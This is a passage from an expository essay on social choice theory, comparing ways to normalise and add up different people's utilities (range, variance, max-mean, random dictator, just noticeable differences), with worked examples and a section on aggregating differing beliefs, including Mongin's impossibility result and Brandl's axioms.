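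Ratios and average losses can give opposite impressions of the same result. With 10,000 people, a share of the best total proportional to 1/√n could be around 1%. Suppose the best allocation has a total utility of 100 and the mechanism achieves 1. The mechanism loses 99% of the available utility, but the average loss is only 99/10,000, or about 0.01, because nearly everyone gets almost nothing either way. How bad this is depends on whether we care about the 100 people who could have benefited or about the average person. The share also depends on where we set zero. If we measured everyone's utility from a point one unit below their worst object, the totals would be 10,100 and 10,001, and the share would be about 99%.

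Research on voting often uses a similar ratio called distortion. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) defines it as the highest possible total utility divided by the expected total utility from a voting rule, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the voters' rankings. Each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Without a restriction like this, one voter's utility could outweigh everyone else's by any factor, and no rule that uses only rankings could guarantee anything.

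Plurality voting, for example, has a distortion of the order of m² with m candidates. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them values the winner at 1/m or more, since a voter's favourite can't score below that voter's average across the candidates. Averaged over all voters, the winner's utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no candidate's can exceed 1. No rule that picks a winner from the rankings without using chance can guarantee a lower order of distortion, but rules that use chance can reduce it to the order of √m.

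The sum-to-1 scale divides each utility by the voter's total without first subtracting the minimum, so it needs a meaningful zero point. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Subtracting 1 from each leaves the voter's vNM preferences unchanged, but the new utilities of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The same preferences can therefore give an option different totals when utilities are added across voters.

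*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* describes normalisation partly as "a trick of the trade" for obtaining guarantees, but also derives a conclusion that doesn't require comparisons between people. If an outcome achieves at least half of the highest possible normalised total, no other outcome can give everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much, because its total would then exceed the highest possible. The same holds for any share α, with 1/α in place of 2.

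This conclusion, called α-Pareto optimality, still holds if we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, because twice as much on one scale is still twice as much on the other. A guarantee of one half therefore has the same meaning for lunch as for surgery, without implying that the two losses are equally serious. But the conclusion depends on where we set zero. If Ann's utility could rise from 2 to 4, it would double, but with zero set 10 units lower, the same gain would take her only from 12 to 14. The conclusion is also much weaker than the guarantee it comes from, because a large gain for nearly everyone doesn't violate it if one person fails to benefit enough.

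### Elections and random winners

In the 1970s, Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* developed a measure, later called social utility efficiency, of how effectively voting systems elect someone who represents the voters' preferences. It is usually calculated over many simulated elections as the winner's average total utility minus a randomly chosen candidate's, divided by the best candidate's average total utility minus the random candidate's. A system scores 100% if it always elects the best candidate and 0% if it chooses at random.

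Adding a constant to everyone's utilities has no effect, because the random candidate's utility, which serves as the zero, shifts by the same amount. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number has no effect either. But the measure still depends on how we add up different voters' utilities, even with two candidates. If we normalise each voter's utilities over the two, majority voting always elects the candidate with the higher total, so its efficiency is 100%. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, uses this convention. Weber does not normalise. If the electorate is large and utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, majority voting then scores only about 82%, because it ignores how much each voter cares.

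In Merrill's simulations with more candidates, the Borda count, which awards points by rank, performed well and plurality voting performed poorly. Approval voting and plurality with a runoff were generally in between.

A hopeless candidate can raise the efficiency of a system without changing any result. Suppose three candidates have totals of 60, 50 and 10, and the second wins. A candidate picked at random has an average total of 40, so the efficiency is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 50%. If a fourth candidate with a total of 0 enters and loses, the random average drops to 30 and the efficiency rises to 67%. Everyone's units stay fixed in this example, so the rise comes entirely from the change in the scale's zero point, which is the random average.

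Averaging before dividing also gives more weight to elections with more at stake. Suppose the best candidate is 100 points above the random average in one election and 1 point above it in another. A system that elects the best candidate in the first and does no better than random in the second scores 100/101, or about 99%. If we calculated each election's efficiency and then averaged the two, it would score 50%. Averaging first assumes that a point means the same in both elections. Averaging the efficiencies gives both elections equal weight, even if one is about lunch and the other about surgery.

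### Prices of anarchy

In game theory, the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, with the best possible outcome. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that the usual ratio depends on details that don't affect anyone's behaviour. Suppose drivers choose between two roads and take 20 minutes on average, although a better division of the traffic would cut this to 15. The ratio is 20/15, or 1.33. If the model also includes a 30-minute access road that everyone must use, the ratio falls to 50/45, or 1.11, although the congestion is the same.

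They therefore measure each traveller's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which that person would rather not travel. If travellers' units aren't comparable, their axioms lead to a ranking by the product of the savings, possibly with an exponent for each person, as in Nash's bargaining solution. In a case study of Zurich's road network, their estimates of the same tolls' efficiency differed substantially depending on which comparisons between travellers they allowed.

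*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) applies the idea to vNM utilities, with zero set at a baseline outcome in which nobody gets any resources. Suppose two players each get 2 in equilibrium but would each get 3 if both cooperated. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. The best sum is 6 and the equilibrium sum is 4, so the usual ratio is 3/2. If we multiply the first player's utilities by 3, the equilibrium sum becomes 8 and the best sum becomes 13, reached when only the second player cooperates, so the ratio rises to 13/8. The ratio of the best product to the equilibrium product is 9/4 on either scale, because the factor of 3 cancels. All three ratios match those in the paper's example.

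The product removes the units but doesn't determine the size of the number. Taking the square root of every product leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 9/4 into 3/2. With ten players who could each move from 2 to 3, the ratio of products would be about 58, while the ratio of geometric means would still be 3/2. In their general definition, Shilov and colleagues choose exponents that add up to 1, which gives the geometric mean when everyone counts equally. This choice has a similar effect to population-size stability and, like it, is an addition to the axioms for the ranking.

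With this convention, they prove bounds for games in which each player chooses one resource and gets less from it the more crowded it is. For instance, if a resource yields half as much when its load doubles, the geometric mean in the worst equilibrium is at least half the highest possible.

The result still depends on the baseline. If the two players in the example would each get 0.5 instead of 0 without any resources, their surpluses are 1.5 in equilibrium and 2.5 if both cooperate, so the ratio of products is about 2.8 instead of 2.25. In traffic, the baseline is each traveller's reservation cost, which could be almost anything for a commuter who has no other way to get to work.

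## Does an equal range give everyone an equal say?

Relative utilitarianism limits each person's influence by scaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, so nobody can shift the comparison between two options by more than 1. Without a limit, someone with vastly stronger preferences than everyone else could decide every question. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a person a utility monster.

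This case for equal ranges rests on fairness, so it would hold even if some people have more to gain than others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish it from two other claims. One is that people's best options really are equally good for them, and their worst options equally bad. The other is that there is no fact about how different people's utilities compare, and the common scale is only a device for reaching an equitable agreement. Isbell and Segal argued from fairness, while the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equal ranges follow from the nature of wellbeing, if wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences.

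### The zero-one rule as a claim about wellbeing

*The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) presents an AI-written summary of Hausman's article of the same name. Hausman reportedly thinks the summary is accurate. He criticises the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whatever they feel about it. On this theory, comparing Ira's wellbeing with Jill's means comparing how high each of them is in their own preference ranking.

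If we know only how Ira ranks his options, we can tell whether he is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. We can't place him more precisely by counting the options above and below him, because we can always split one option into several by describing it in more detail. Utilities that measure distances between options make this possible, but only if they have a top and a bottom, since otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both. Ira's position is then the fraction of the distance from bottom to top that he has covered, which is his score on the 0–1 scale. Hausman calls this the zero-one rule and argues that it is the only correct way to compare.

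Hausman argues that the bottoms of Ira's and Jill's rankings are equally bad because neither person's preferences are satisfied there at all, so there is nothing for Jill to have less of than Ira. He also argues that the tops are equally good. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the top but Ira is better off. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's, and she is still at the top. Her preferences are completely satisfied before and after, so her wellbeing hasn't changed. But she now has the same preferences as Ira, satisfied to the same extent, so she must be as well off as he is. Her wellbeing would therefore have both risen and stayed the same, which is impossible.

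Hausman's arguments show that Ira and Jill are at the same point in their utility ranges, in the way that a full cup and a full bath are equally full. But the bath holds more water, and someone who thinks wellbeing is more like the amount of water will deny that Jill's wellbeing stayed the same when her preferences changed. Hausman answers a similar objection from the philosopher James Griffin by saying that the amount must then be something other than the satisfaction of preferences. This is a good reply if vNM utilities are all we have, since they measure the strength of a preference only against the same person's other preferences. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) argues that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail.

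Hausman gives relative utilitarians only limited support. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so he doesn't defend taking the minimum and maximum from the available options. He also thinks the rule gives unacceptable results. Suppose Ira and Jill have the same preferences about everything Jill has thought of, but Ira can also imagine a bliss twice as far above the worst option as Jill's best. If they lead the same life and Jill scores 0.8, Ira scores 0.4, so the rule counts him as half as well off because he can imagine something better. Hausman concludes that we should give up the theory that wellbeing is preference satisfaction.

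One objection Hausman discusses is that the rule is like measuring temperature on a separate scale for each liquid, from its freezing point to its boiling point. In a room at 20°C, water is 20% of the way up its scale and ethanol about 70%, but the ethanol isn't hotter. Hausman replies that it would be hotter if "hot" meant only position between those two points, and that the remedy is a better concept of heat.

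### When people have different amounts at stake

The economist Peter Hammond gave an example involving a greedy person and an undemanding one. Suppose Ben's utility rises steadily until he has 10 units of some good, and Ann's until she has 1,000. Bringing each of them to 90% of their maximum utility takes 9 units for Ben and 900 for Ann. Hausman agrees that this is unfair, and again blames the theory of wellbeing for it.

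Grilo objects that the zero-one rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best count as much as a human's. Even if bacteria have no preferences that matter morally, the objection still applies to animals that do. Someone who defends equal ranges as a fair procedure among citizens can avoid the problem by not giving bacteria or animals a say, but the interests of those left out would then have to count in some other way.

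Differences in stakes between decisions are easier to accommodate. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which rescale within each decision, from broad ones, which rescale over all the decisions someone might face. With a broad method, Ann can have a lot at stake in one decision and little in another, although her total over all decisions is fixed. All narrow methods, not only the one that uses the range, can lead to the cycles described earlier, because they all reduce to majority voting when there are two options. Broad methods are harder to apply, because we would need to know where each option lies among all the options a person might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they are looking for a standard of correctness, which need not be easy to apply.

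### Equalising the variance

MacAskill and colleagues are mainly concerned with someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other. Theories take the place of people, and the person's degree of belief in a theory takes the place of the number of people who share a preference. The aim is "equal say", meaning that theories the person finds equally likely should have equal influence on what the person does.

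They argue that equal ranges fail this test. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On the 0–1 scale, lying loses 1 under the absolutist theory. If saving her family of four counts as four of the 20 billion lives that the utilitarian scale spans, it gains only 0.0000000002 under the utilitarian theory. Under this normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only one in 100 million. The absolutist theory has this much influence because almost every option falls at one end of its scale or the other, while most of the utilitarian scale covers outcomes that almost never occur.

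MacAskill and colleagues propose equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. To do this, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose a town is choosing between four equally likely sites for a swimming pool.

| | a | b | c | d | Range | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
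| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Ann's mean score is 0.25. Her squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, so her standard deviation is about 0.43. Ben's scores are all 0.5 away from his mean, so his standard deviation is 0.5. With equal ranges, a, b and c tie with a total of 1 each. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation makes the variances equal, and a then wins with 2.31, against 2 each for b and c.

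Ben has the lowest weight possible with a range of 1, because a standard deviation is largest when half the scores are at each end. There is no highest weight. If there were 100 sites and Ann liked only one of them, her standard deviation would be about 0.1 and her weight about 10, five times that of someone who liked half of them. Someone who disliked one site and liked the other 99 would have the same weight as Ann, so her weight doesn't compensate her for liking few sites. It depends on how many pairs of sites she has a preference between.

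### Two definitions of equal say

MacAskill and colleagues' first argument for variance treats a person's scores as the coordinates of a point. Someone who gives every option the same score has no influence, so we can measure a person's say by the distance from their point to the nearest point where all coordinates are equal. For scores of −4 and 1, that nearest point is (−1.5, −1.5), and the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. In general, every coordinate of the nearest point is the person's mean score, so the distance is √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options. When everyone faces the same options, equal distances therefore mean equal variances.

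This assumes straight-line distance. If we add up the differences between coordinates instead, equal say means an equal average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, the distance is half the range, so equal say means equal ranges, as in relative utilitarianism. Ann's and Ben's distances are 0.87 and 1 by the straight-line measure, 1 and 2 by the sum, and 0.5 each by the largest difference. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they don't think this is decisive. The idea of influence doesn't seem to favour any of the three.

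Their second argument uses voting power, the probability that a vote will be decisive if every way the others could vote is equally likely. Suppose Ann's small contribution is added to a large total that we know nothing about. It reverses the order of a and b only if the others' totals for a and b are almost equal. The probability that it does so is proportional to the difference between her scores for a and b, since a larger difference can overturn a larger lead. Equalising everyone's chance of being decisive therefore means equalising the average difference between each person's scores for two options.

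But how much a person gains by being decisive also matters. Ann's expected gain is the probability of reversing the order multiplied by the difference between the two scores, so it is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference between two options is twice the variance. Equalising expected gains therefore equalises the variance, provided we measure the gains on the normalised scale we use to make the decision.

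The four sites form six pairs. Ann cares about three of them and Ben about four. If we multiply Ann's scores by s and Ben's by t, their expected gains are equal when 3s² = 4t², so s is about 1.15 times t, the same ratio as 2.31 to 2. If only the chance of being decisive matters, 3s = 4t, so s is about 1.33 times t.

I find this second argument more persuasive than the first, because it defines influence by its effects.

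Its weak point is the assumption that we don't know which sites are popular. In a real town we usually have some idea, and a person who cares about the two leading sites has more influence than one who cares about the others.

### How many options are there?

To calculate a mean or a variance, we need a probability for every option. Suppose b and c are the same site with different tiles, and nobody cares about the tiles. If we count them as one site, Ann scores the three sites at 1, 0 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0, 1 and 0. Their scores now have the same standard deviation, so a ties with Ben's site instead of winning. Range normalisation gives a tie whether we count b and c as one site or two.

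We could keep b and c separate and give each a probability of one-sixth, which has the same effect as merging them. But someone has to choose the probabilities, and the choice can decide the result. If the probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.05 each for b and c, and 0.4 for d, the standard deviations are 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben, and Ben's sites win.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before learning anything. These don't change as evidence comes in, so the weights stay the same from one decision to the next. But people may have different priors, so a group would have to agree on one.

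In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes a further problem. He normalises over policies, which specify what to do in each situation that might arise. Suppose Ann cares only about what the town does if the summer is wet, and Ben only about what it does if the summer is dry. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and the town has four options in each case. Ann likes one of the wet-summer options, and Ben likes one of the dry-summer options. Their utilities then have equal standard deviations over the 16 possible policies.

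Now suppose that in a dry summer the builder's bid is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink. The town could choose differently depending on the ink, so there are now 64 policies. Nobody cares about ink, but Ben's expected utility is now an average over two separate choices, which makes extreme values rarer. His standard deviation falls by about 29%, so his weight rises by 41%. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because it means we can't set irrelevant facts aside. Equalising ranges passes this test and the test of duplicate options, and gives the same weight to a person and to someone with exactly opposite preferences. Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the methods he compares but concedes that it has the best formal properties.

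### Max-mean and the random dictator

Armstrong is more attracted to max-mean normalisation, which equalises the distance between each person's best option and their average over all options. The average is what a person can expect from a random choice, so everyone stands to gain the same amount by taking control of a decision that would otherwise be random. He sees less reason to care about the worst option, because nobody is trying to bring it about.

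For the swimming pool, this distance is 0.75 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, so Ben gets 1.5 times Ann's weight and his sites win. MacAskill and colleagues object that max-mean gives different weights to people with opposite preferences. Ann's opposite, who dislikes only a and has scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, has an average of 0.75 and a distance of 0.25, and so would get three times Ann's weight.

Max-mean also depends on how we count the options, and its random choice may include options that everyone considers absurd. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong therefore replaces the random choice with a random dictator, a person picked at random who chooses their favourite option. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the difference between the utility of their best option and their expected utility under this procedure. Duplicate options and options that are nobody's favourite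 no longer affect the weights.

The new problem is that people who agree with many others gain weight. Suppose nine people score x, y and z at 1, 0.95 and 0, and a tenth scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1. A random dictator chooses x with probability 0.9. Each of the nine therefore expects a score of 0.9, which is 0.1 below their best, and gets a weight of 10. The tenth expects 0.1, which is 0.9 below their best, and gets a weight of about 1.1. Together the nine outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Relative utilitarianism would choose the compromise, y, over x by 9.45 to 9. With the new weights, the nine lose 4.5 in moving from x to y and the tenth gains only 1, so x wins. Armstrong describes this as double counting and says that the obvious remedies create discontinuities.

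### Just noticeable differences

All these methods use only a person's utilities and, in some cases, probabilities or other people's preferences. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 instead equating the smallest differences that people can perceive. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) develops this idea. It starts from the fact that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, although everyone can taste a thousand. In the paper's model, Ann prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is larger than a threshold δ, her just noticeable difference, and her utility is given a weight of 1/δ.

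They derive these weights from an axiom called Consistency. If a change affects only what Ann consumes, society must prefer it exactly when she does. Suppose Ann's consumption improves by δ, the largest improvement she doesn't notice. By Consistency, society's threshold must lie at the same point, so the improvement is worth one threshold on society's scale. The same is true of a one-threshold improvement for Ben, so society must value the two equally. Adding up such steps gives a weighted sum.

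The axiom is strong because it forbids society to be more sensitive to a change than the person affected. A planner who thinks that an improvement Ann doesn't notice is still a small improvement will reject the axiom, and has no reason to accept Edgeworth's weights.

Unlike equal ranges, this method allows people to have different amounts at stake. If Ann can distinguish 10 steps between her worst and best options and Ben can distinguish 50, Ben's full range counts five times as much as hers. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, two colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, want a single parking space near an office. Two stairs on the way to the office are a noticeable obstacle for the wheelchair user but not for the colleague who can walk, so the wheelchair user should get the space. The method also works when utility has no upper or lower limit, as Argenziano and Gilboa assume, whereas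 range normalisation does not.

Argenziano and Gilboa give a counterexample to their own approach, in which two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many steps in quality between the bottles and a layperson notices few, so the connoisseur gets the better one. This seems unfair if the connoisseur developed the taste by drinking good wine that the layperson never had. They suggest that addressing this would require a model in which people's sensitivity changes over time. Under range normalisation, if each person cares only about which bottle they get, the two ways of sharing the wine tie, however slightly the layperson prefers the better bottle.

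The table compares the methods for the swimming pool, with all four sites equally likely where probabilities matter.

| Method | What it makes equal for everyone | Ann's weight divided by Ben's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1 | a, b and c tie |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 1.15 | a |
| Mean difference | Average difference between two options | 1.33 | a |
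| Median deviation | Average distance from the median | 2 | a |
| Max-mean | Best minus average | 0.67 | b and c tie |
| Random dictator | Best minus expected result of a random dictator | 1 | a, b and c tie |
| Just noticeable differences | Smallest perceptible difference | Ben's threshold divided by Ann's | Depends on the thresholds |

### More than one common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when it is consistent to treat people's utilities as having a common unit. In the simplest case, an extra dollar always raises everyone's utility by 1, so a dollar is the common unit. They generalise this to any rule for changing one outcome into another by a given amount, t. If the change always raises everyone's utility by t, it provides a common unit, and they call the utilities interpersonally comparable.

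Suppose we change a lottery over the four sites by taking 2t of probability from d and adding t to each of a and b. This raises Ann's and Ben's normalised utilities by t each, so the change is a common unit for them. If we instead take 3t from d and add 2t to a and t to b, Ann's normalised utility rises by 2t and Ben's by t. We could use this change as the common unit just as consistently, but we would have to halve Ann's scale, which would give her half of Ben's weight.

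Caradonna and Raines show that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's weighted sums and Nash's product of utilities (which becomes a sum when you take logarithms) all add up comparable utilities in this sense, and differ only in the unit. If people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every consistent sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them. Choosing among them takes what Caradonna and Raines call "additional economic or normative considerations". They don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

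### Score voting and exaggeration

So far we have assumed that people's utilities are known. In score voting, also called range voting, voters report them by giving every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If everyone reports their normalised utilities truthfully, score voting is relative utilitarianism with the candidates as the reference set.

Voters can often do better by exaggerating. Suppose Ann's normalised utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other voters' scores add up to 10 for x, 10.5 for y and 3 for z. If she votes honestly, y beats x by 11.1 to 11. If she gives y a score of 0, x beats y by 11 to 10.5.

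Even a voter who knows nothing about the other voters has a reason to exaggerate. Raising y's score makes y more likely to beat z, which Ann would like, and more likely to beat x, which she wouldn't. In a large election, each extra hundredth of a point has about the same effect on these chances. If the first hundredth is worth adding, so are all the others, and Ann should raise y's score to 1; otherwise she should lower it to 0. Score voting then becomes approval voting, in which voters accept or reject each candidate.

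Variance normalisation removes this incentive under certain conditions. Suppose Ann thinks every pair of candidates is equally likely to be nearly tied. The expected benefit of her ballot is then proportional to the sum, over the three pairs, of the difference between her reported scores multiplied by the difference between her true utilities.

| Scores for x, y, z | Benefit with equal ranges | Benefit with equal variances |
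|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 1.52 | 3.70 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.60 | 3.39 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.40 | 2.97 |

With equal ranges, Ann does best by raising y's score to 1. With equal variances, exaggerating increases the spread of her scores and the system shrinks all of them, so the voting-power argument also shows why she does best by scoring the options honestly.

The result depends on what voters believe about the election. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned the decision theorist Abram Demski that voters in practice are far from agreeing on who is likely to win. He added that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad under quadratic voting, which, like variance normalisation, limits the sum of the squares of a voter's scores.

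Ann can gain a lot from a dishonest ballot when only x and y have a chance of winning, because she then wants the largest possible gap between their scores. If ballots are scaled to equal variance, her best ballot gives x a score of 1, y a score of 0 and z a score of 0.5, since a score midway between the other two adds nothing to the variance. This ballot gives her about 2.5 times as much influence on the race between x and y as an honest one would, but it places z, her worst candidate, above y.

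Suppose 50 voters do this for x and another 50 do it for y. All three candidates tie at 50 points before normalisation, and they still tie afterwards because all the ballots have the same spread. A single supporter of z can then elect z, whom the other 100 voters like least. Under score voting, those 100 voters could exaggerate just as much while giving z a score of 0, and z would lose by 50 points to 1.

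## What changes when people disagree about probabilities?

So far, everyone has accepted the same probabilities, such as the 10% chance that Ann's house burns down. If Ann still thought the chance was 10% but Ben thought it was 40%, we would have to decide whose probability to use before calculating anyone's expected utility.

Leonard Savage developed the standard theory for such cases in 1954. In it, people choose between acts instead of lotteries, and an act yields an outcome in each state of the world. For example, insuring the house is an act, and "fire" and "no fire" are states. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they maximise expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities for the states, called the person's belief. The preferences determine the belief uniquely, but leave the zero and unit of the utility scale arbitrary.

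If everyone assigns the same probabilities, adding up people's normalised utilities and then taking the expectation gives the same total as taking each person's expectation first and then adding. If people assign different probabilities, we can either calculate each person's expected utility from their own probabilities, or combine the probabilities into a single set and use it for everyone.

### Two men who both want to fight

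Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, which the loser won't survive. Call them Ben and Carl. Suppose each scores winning at 1, not fighting at 0.7 and losing at 0, and each gives himself an 85% chance of winning. (The original example has utilities of 1, 0 and −5, so not fighting would score 0.83.)

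| | Fight | Don't fight |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, by his own belief | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Carl, by his own belief | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Ben, by the average belief | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Carl, by the average belief | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1 | 1.4 |

Ben puts his chance of winning at 85%, and Carl puts Ben's chance at 15%. Averaging their estimates gives each man an even chance. Both want to fight, but under the averaged probabilities both do better by not fighting.

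The result doesn't depend on taking the average. If Ben's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth p to him and 1 − p to Carl, so the total is 1 whatever p is. The men's estimates of their chances add up to 170%, so at least one of them is overconfident, and we don't need to know which. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

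Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that society need not follow a unanimous preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some inhabitants dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others cherish the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect a little extra convenience and no other change. Mongin doesn't conclude that society should reject the bridge, because the conflicting reasons don't support that either.

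### Mongin's impossibility result

The problem goes beyond a few odd cases. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and that society's do too. If people's beliefs and utilities are varied enough and society must follow every unanimous strict preference, then society's belief or its utility function must be the same as one particular person's, which makes that person a kind of dictator. The strong Pareto condition also requires society to be indifferent if everyone is, and to prefer an act if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Under the same assumptions, no social preference satisfies this stronger condition.

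Suppose, for example, that Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Each would like a concert ticket and doesn't care whether the other gets one. There is also a roulette wheel whose odds everyone accepts.

For Ann, a ticket if it rains is just as good as a 90% chance of a ticket from the wheel. Ben is indifferent between the two, so society must be too. If society values Ann's ticket at all, it must give rain a probability of 90%. But the same reasoning about a ticket for Ben gives rain a probability of 10%. Society can avoid the contradiction only by giving one of the tickets no value, which means ignoring that person's preferences.

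One solution is to weaken the Pareto condition, and another is to let society violate some of Savage's axioms. Peitler and Schlag classify Brandl's rule as the first kind of solution and a rule by Yves Sprumont as the second.

### Brandl's axioms

Brandl calls his rule belief-averaged relative utilitarianism. It averages people's beliefs, adds up their normalised utilities, and ranks acts by the expected total under the average belief. His six axioms apply to groups that new members can join:

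- **Restricted monotonicity.** Suppose a group is indifferent between acts f and g, and then Carl joins. If Carl and the group agree on how likely f is to yield each outcome, and likewise for g, the enlarged group ranks f and g as Carl does.
- **Independence of redundant acts.** Suppose that for every act, there is one in a smaller set that everyone finds equally good. If people change their preferences in a way that keeps this true and leaves their preferences within the smaller set alone, society's ranking of that set stays the same. (The smaller set must contain all the acts that one can build from certain events and outcomes.)
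- **Faithfulness.** A group of one has the preferences of its only member. Otherwise, society could add the fixed preferences of an imaginary extra person to every group.
- **No belief imposition.** A group doesn't adopt one member's belief unless the others would have arrived at it without that member.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in people's preferences lead only to small changes in society's, in the special sense discussed earlier.
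- **Anonymity.** Society's preferences stay the same if people exchange theirs.

The first two axioms matter most, and both adapt axioms of Dhillon and Mertens. Brandl explains the restriction on monotonicity with a decision-maker who consults experts. Suppose act f yields outcome a in one state and b in another, while g yields c in both. Ann is 90% sure of the first state and scores a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0.9, so she values both acts at 0.9, and the decision-maker is indifferent after hearing her.

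The decision-maker then asks a second expert, Ben, who is 90% sure of the other state and scores a, b and c at 0, 1 and 0.8. Ben values f at 0.9 and g at 0.8, so without the restriction his view would lead the decision-maker to choose f. But Ann likes f because she expects it to give a, while Ben likes it because he expects it to give b, which Ann scores at 0. If the decision-maker averages their beliefs and adds their utilities, g scores 1.7 and f scores 1.

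Brandl proves that his rule is the only one that satisfies all six axioms when there are at least four outcomes. He leaves open whether three outcomes would be enough, and whether the axiom against imposing beliefs is needed once we assume anonymity.

### How the proof arrives at an average

Restricted monotonicity and faithfulness together imply a condition that Gilboa and colleagues had proposed. Under this condition, society is indifferent between two acts if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem applies to acts with agreed probabilities, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. More surprisingly, society's belief must also be a weighted average of people's beliefs, even though the condition applies only when people agree on the probabilities.

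Suppose everyone thinks that an event has a probability of ½, and society doesn't find two outcomes, x and y, equally good. One gamble gives x if the event happens and y otherwise, and another gives y if it happens and x otherwise. Everyone sees both gambles as an even chance of x or y, so everyone is indifferent between them, and so is society. Since society doesn't find x and y equally good, it must also give the event a probability of ½.

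Suppose Ann gives events E and F a probability of 0.6 each and Ben gives them 0.2 each, but society gives 0.4 to E and 0.5 to F. Because beliefs in this framework let us divide events as finely as we like, we can construct an event whose probability, for Ann, Ben and society alike, is halfway between that of F and that of E not happening. Its probability is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 for Ann, (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 for Ben, and (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 for society. But Ann and Ben agree on 0.5, so society must also give the event 0.5, which contradicts the 0.55.

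Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on people's probabilities for that event. A similar construction shows that if everyone's probability for one event is halfway between their probabilities for two others, society's probability for that event is also halfway between its probabilities for the other two. This makes society's probability a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

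Restricted monotonicity then has the same role that monotonicity had for Dhillon and Mertens. If Carl joins Ann and Ben, the new group's belief is a mixture of his belief and Ann and Ben's group belief, so the ratio between Ann's and Ben's weights stays the same. The size of each person's weights relative to other people's therefore depends only on that person's own preferences.

The weight on Ann's belief could still be negative, so that society would assign rain a lower probability because she assigns it a higher one. If her weight were positive for some preferences and negative for others, then by continuity it would be zero in some group of two, and the other member would impose a belief on her. If it were always negative, society would assign some event a negative probability in some profile.

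Independence of redundant acts then makes each person's weights constant. As in Börgers and Choo's proof, a chain of changes connects any two of Ann's possible utility functions, and no step can alter her weights. By the same axiom, a change in her belief can't alter them either.

Finally, anonymity makes the weights equal. If Ann's belief had a weight of 0.6 and Ben's 0.4, society would put the chance of rain at 58%. If they swapped preferences, it would be 42%. Anonymity requires the same answer both times, which only equal weights give. Without anonymity, each person has one fixed weight for beliefs and another for utilities, so society could trust Ann's judgement more than Ben's while counting their utilities equally.

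### Why only utilities need rescaling

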